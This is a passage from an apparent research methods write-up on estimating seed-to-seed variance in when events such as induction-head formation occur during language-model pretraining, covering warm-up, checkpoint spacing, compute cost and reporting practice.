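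The warm-up can change in the same way, because many recipes define it as a share of the run. Aoyama and colleagues use 1%, which is 1,430 steps in a run of 143,000 but only 50 in a run of 5,000. Pythia's induction heads form between steps 500 and 2,000, depending on the criterion, so a shorter warm-up could easily change when they form. In Howe's small models, halving the learning rate more than doubled the interval between the first previous-token head and induction.

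Some newer recipes hold the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it only at the end, which makes early stopping easier. However, the warm-up may still differ between shorter and longer runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* uses such a schedule, with a warm-up of 1,000 steps in its 21B-token runs and 2,000 in its longer ones, and it warns against comparing the two sets at 21B tokens.

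Each run should continue until it has clearly passed the criterion. Suppose the event typically comes at step 1,500 and the seed spread is 0.3. If every run stops at step 2,000, about 17% will stop before the event, and a researcher who drops those runs will underestimate the spread. Saving the optimiser's state along with the weights lets the researcher resume a run that stopped too soon. If a run might never reach the event, the researcher should fix a maximum length in advance and record the date as "after" that step.

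The criterion also has to work on a short run. Such a run has no final score, so a fixed threshold is a more natural choice than half the final score. Fitting three straight lines, as Aoyama and colleagues do, requires enough training after the climb to establish the plateau.

Checkpoints should be closest together where the researcher expects the event. A gap between checkpoints adds an error equal to its width on the log scale divided by √12. To keep that error below a third of a seed spread of 0.1, each checkpoint's step number should be no more than about 12% higher than the previous one's. About 20 checkpoints at that spacing cover steps 500 to 5,000. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a 1B model takes up 2 gigabytes, so 20 checkpoints from each of ten runs take up about 400 gigabytes, not counting optimiser states.

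### Reproducing the released run first

Before training any new seeds, it is worth repeating the released run over the same stretch, starting from the released weights at step 0 and using the original batches. Pythia makes the comparison easy because it has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on. In the first few steps, the copy should match the released weights apart from rounding. A larger difference points to a changed setting, such as a different default in newer software. Such a change would affect all the new seeds in the same way and look like a difference between recipes.

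Later in training, the weights of the copy and the released run will diverge even if everything is correct, because small early differences can grow. At that stage, it is more useful to check that their losses and head scores still agree to within the spread of the new seeds. Only one of the two should count towards the number of runs, because they share their initial weights and data, and counting both would tend to make the seed spread look too small.

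A training recipe is easiest to reproduce when the developer has published the code, settings and processed data. Van der Wal and colleagues used the original Pythia code and settings for their new seeds and released the shuffled, tokenised data for each seed. For a family without such records, short runs may only approximate the recipe, in which case their seed-to-seed spread partly reflects a different recipe.

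### Why late events are expensive

The compute needed to train a new seed grows in proportion to how far into training the event occurs. Training one seed of a 1B model to 100B tokens takes a third of the compute of a full Pythia run, so ten seeds take more than three full runs. In OLMo 1B, attention sinks reach 10% of the heads between 117B and 264B tokens. Training ten seeds to 264B would take 2,640B tokens, or 87% of the whole OLMo run. A 7B model would need seven times as much compute for the same number of tokens.

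With less money, the sensible compromise is to train fewer seeds. Training three new seeds to 100B tokens costs about as much as one full Pythia run. The released run brings the total to four. The gap between their average and a single run of the other family would then have to be large to pass, at least 3.6 times the seed spread.

Starting from a released checkpoint shortly before the event and continuing with new batches takes less compute than training from scratch, but will usually understate the seed spread. Ten branches from a checkpoint at 80B tokens, each trained to 100B, would take two thirds of the compute of a full run, while ten new runs to 100B would take more than three times that of a full run. The branches share their first 80B tokens, so any early accident that made the original run fast or slow affects all of them, and they can't differ in the early changes that mattered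 most in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues. If the branches still differ by as much as the two families do, variation between runs is enough to explain the gap, but close agreement between branches doesn't rule out that explanation.

### Borrowing a spread from another size

A researcher who cannot train new runs can use the seed-to-seed spread from a smaller model in the same family, or from another family of similar size. This works if the spread changes little with scale, or changes in a known direction. There is little evidence on this, and most of it concerns accuracy.

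The largest models with ten seeds are the Llama-2-7B runs in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). All ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights, so their spread doesn't include the variance that changing the data order would add.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* provides a more recent check at 3B parameters, with three ordinary runs of 21B tokens each that differed in both initial weights and data order. Their average accuracies over ten benchmarks were 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%, a range of 0.5 percentage points. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, the range was 1.6 points. The table compares the standard deviations on four benchmarks that both papers report.

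| Benchmark | Questions | 3B, three seeds | 7B, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 0.35 points | 0.12 points |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 0.82 | 2.04 |

The larger model has the smaller spread on only two of the four benchmarks, so these figures show no general trend with size. They also don't isolate the effect of size, because the 3B scores are averages over six checkpoints, which removes some noise, and the 7B runs trained on ten times as many tokens. The 3B spread comes from only three seeds, so the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

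The choice of benchmark matters more than model size. At 7B, the spread on COPA is 17 times the spread on HellaSwag, probably in large part because COPA has only a hundred questions. The same questions can also give different spreads in different formats. The 7B runs had a standard deviation of 0.49 points on MMLU in its usual multiple-choice format, but 0.12 when the model scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. A borrowed spread should therefore come from the same test in the same format.

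The 3B seeds give a rough baseline for final scores. The average over ten benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.25 points across seeds, so two single runs of other recipes would have to differ by about 1.5 points for the difference to be distinguishable from seed variance. For BLiMP, the standard deviation is 0.8 points and the threshold is about 5 points.

### Accuracy is not timing

None of these results shows how much the timing of an event varies between seeds at 3B or 7B. In MMLU's usual format, the ten 7B runs still scored close to chance after 210B tokens, so their small spread comes from models that hadn't yet learned to answer. A 13B model trained on the same data mixture improved suddenly at about 800B tokens. Ten seeds of that model might have improved at the same time or hundreds of billions of tokens apart, and we couldn't tell which from a spread measured before the jump.

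*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* also finds that the spread in accuracy stays fairly constant as scores improve, and suggests that its estimates may extend to longer training. This helps when comparing finished models, but there is no similar finding for dates.

The most encouraging result on timing is from Aoyama and colleagues, who found no effect of model size on when induction heads form in models from 50M to about 7B parameters. But this result is about the typical formation time. They repeated runs with new seeds only at 50M, so we don't know whether formation time varies as little between seeds at 7B.

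Howe found that five Pythia models of three sizes all acquired induction between steps 512 and 1,000. If size has no effect, these five count as draws from one distribution, and the method used earlier for ten events in a single gap gives a loose upper limit of about 0.44 on their spread. Even this limit may be too low, because the original Pythia sizes trained on the same batches in the same order.

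PolyPythias would allow a better test. A researcher could record when one event occurs in ten runs at each of five sizes, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the seed spread against the logarithm of model size, and extend it to larger models. If the true relationship is a straight line, the estimate for 1B would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, and the estimate for 7B to within about 2.3. The event has to come late enough in training for Pythia's checkpoints to show differences in timing between runs. An unusual spread at one size could also easily tilt the line, and the wide spread at 410M may come from a single late run.

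*Signal and Noise* is a more direct source for models of about 1B weights. Its release contains twenty 1B models, ten that differ only in initial weights and ten that differ only in data order. It also includes benchmark results for about 3,200 intermediate checkpoints, or 160 per run, which should be enough to find when benchmark accuracy rises under each seed. Finding when an attention head forms also requires the weights of those checkpoints, so users would need to check which ones are available.

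Together, the two groups put bounds on the variance when both sources change, which neither group measures directly. On average, that variance is at least as large as the larger of the two groups' variances and no larger than their sum. If both groups had a spread of 0.10, the full seed spread would lie between 0.10 and 0.14, ignoring the error from estimating each group's spread with only ten runs.

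A borrowed spread, whatever its source, is most useful as a scale for measuring the gap. Dividing the break-even spread by the borrowed one shows how many times larger the true spread could be than the borrowed one before the conclusion fails. This factor is 1.6 for Xu's induction-head dates and about four for Howe's. Reporting it lets readers judge whether the borrowed spread is good enough.

### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

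A benchmark score rises and falls a little from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training, and a single run is enough to measure this variation. *Signal and Noise* reports that a 1B model's accuracy on the ARC Challenge science questions spanned a range of 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints.

The paper tests whether this fluctuation can stand in for seed noise. For each benchmark, it divides the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores by their mean, then compares the result with the noise from other sources. The fluctuation explained 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from initial weights, 86% in noise from data order, and 95% in checkpoint noise over the whole run. A benchmark that is unsteady at the end of one run is therefore very likely to vary between seeds too.

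These percentages measure how closely the two kinds of noise rise and fall together, so the figure would be 100% even if seed noise were exactly twice the checkpoint noise on every benchmark. A range of 1.7 points over 30 checkpoints suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4, whereas the ten 7B runs had a seed standard deviation of 0.87 on the same benchmark. This is only a hint that checkpoint noise may be smaller, because the models differ. To convert one into the other, a researcher needs at least one recipe with repeated runs, measured on the same test and with similar checkpoint spacing.

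In one of the 3B experiments, checkpoint noise was much smaller than the variation between seeds. The experiment measured how much a short warm-up on artificial data improved a model's ability to repeat a list from earlier in the text. The change in prediction error was −0.073, +0.014 and −0.040 under three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.044. Within each pair of runs, the difference fluctuated by about 0.03 between checkpoints. Averaging over six checkpoints, as the paper does, should reduce that to about 0.013 if the fluctuations are independent. The standard deviation across seeds was over three times as large.

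Checkpoint noise is still a good first screen for final scores, because one can rule out a difference that disappears at a neighbouring checkpoint without a seed baseline. In the same paper, the effect of the warm-up on BLiMP changed sign in six of twelve comparisons depending on whether the score came from the last checkpoint or an average over the second half of training. In one comparison, a gain of 2.9 points at the last checkpoint became a loss of 0.3 in the average.

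For dates, even a perfect measure of checkpoint noise would not help. Suppose each run follows the same curve f with its own delay d on the log scale, plus a small fluctuation e at each checkpoint:

score at time t = f(ln t − d) + e.

The seed spread in timing is the standard deviation of d across runs. Each run has only one value of d, so comparing checkpoints within a run measures only the checkpoint noise, e. Near the end of training the curve is flat, so a delay has no effect on the score. Two recipes could therefore have the same checkpoint noise and final scores but timing spreads of 0.05 and 0.5.

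The delay affects scores only while the curve is climbing. With the earlier invented trajectory's slope of 0.52 per log unit, a timing spread of 0.3 would make scores differ between seeds by about 0.16 during the climb. A baseline estimated from checkpoint noise of 0.02 would miss nearly all of that variation.

### What to report without a baseline

A comparison of two single runs can still be useful even without new seeds, suitable repeats or close relatives. In that case, the paper should include the following.

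- The last checkpoint that fails and the first that passes in each run, in both steps and tokens, together with the criterion and the test texts.
- The smallest ratio between the dates that those intervals allow, and its break-even spread.
- The number of events examined, and which of them the researchers had chosen before seeing the results.
- The nearest published seed spread, with the event, model size, number of runs and sources of randomness behind it. If no spread exists for a similar event, the paper should state that.
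- The scores at every checkpoint, so that others can apply a different criterion or add new seeds later.

The claim should refer to the released runs, including in the title and abstract. For Xu's induction heads, it could read: "In the released runs, Pythia 1B had at least three induction heads by step 3,000, and OLMo 1B had fewer than three at step 5,000. This gap exceeds seed noise only if the seed spread is below 0.16. The nearest estimate is 0.10, from models with 50M weights, and neither recipe has repeated runs at 1B."
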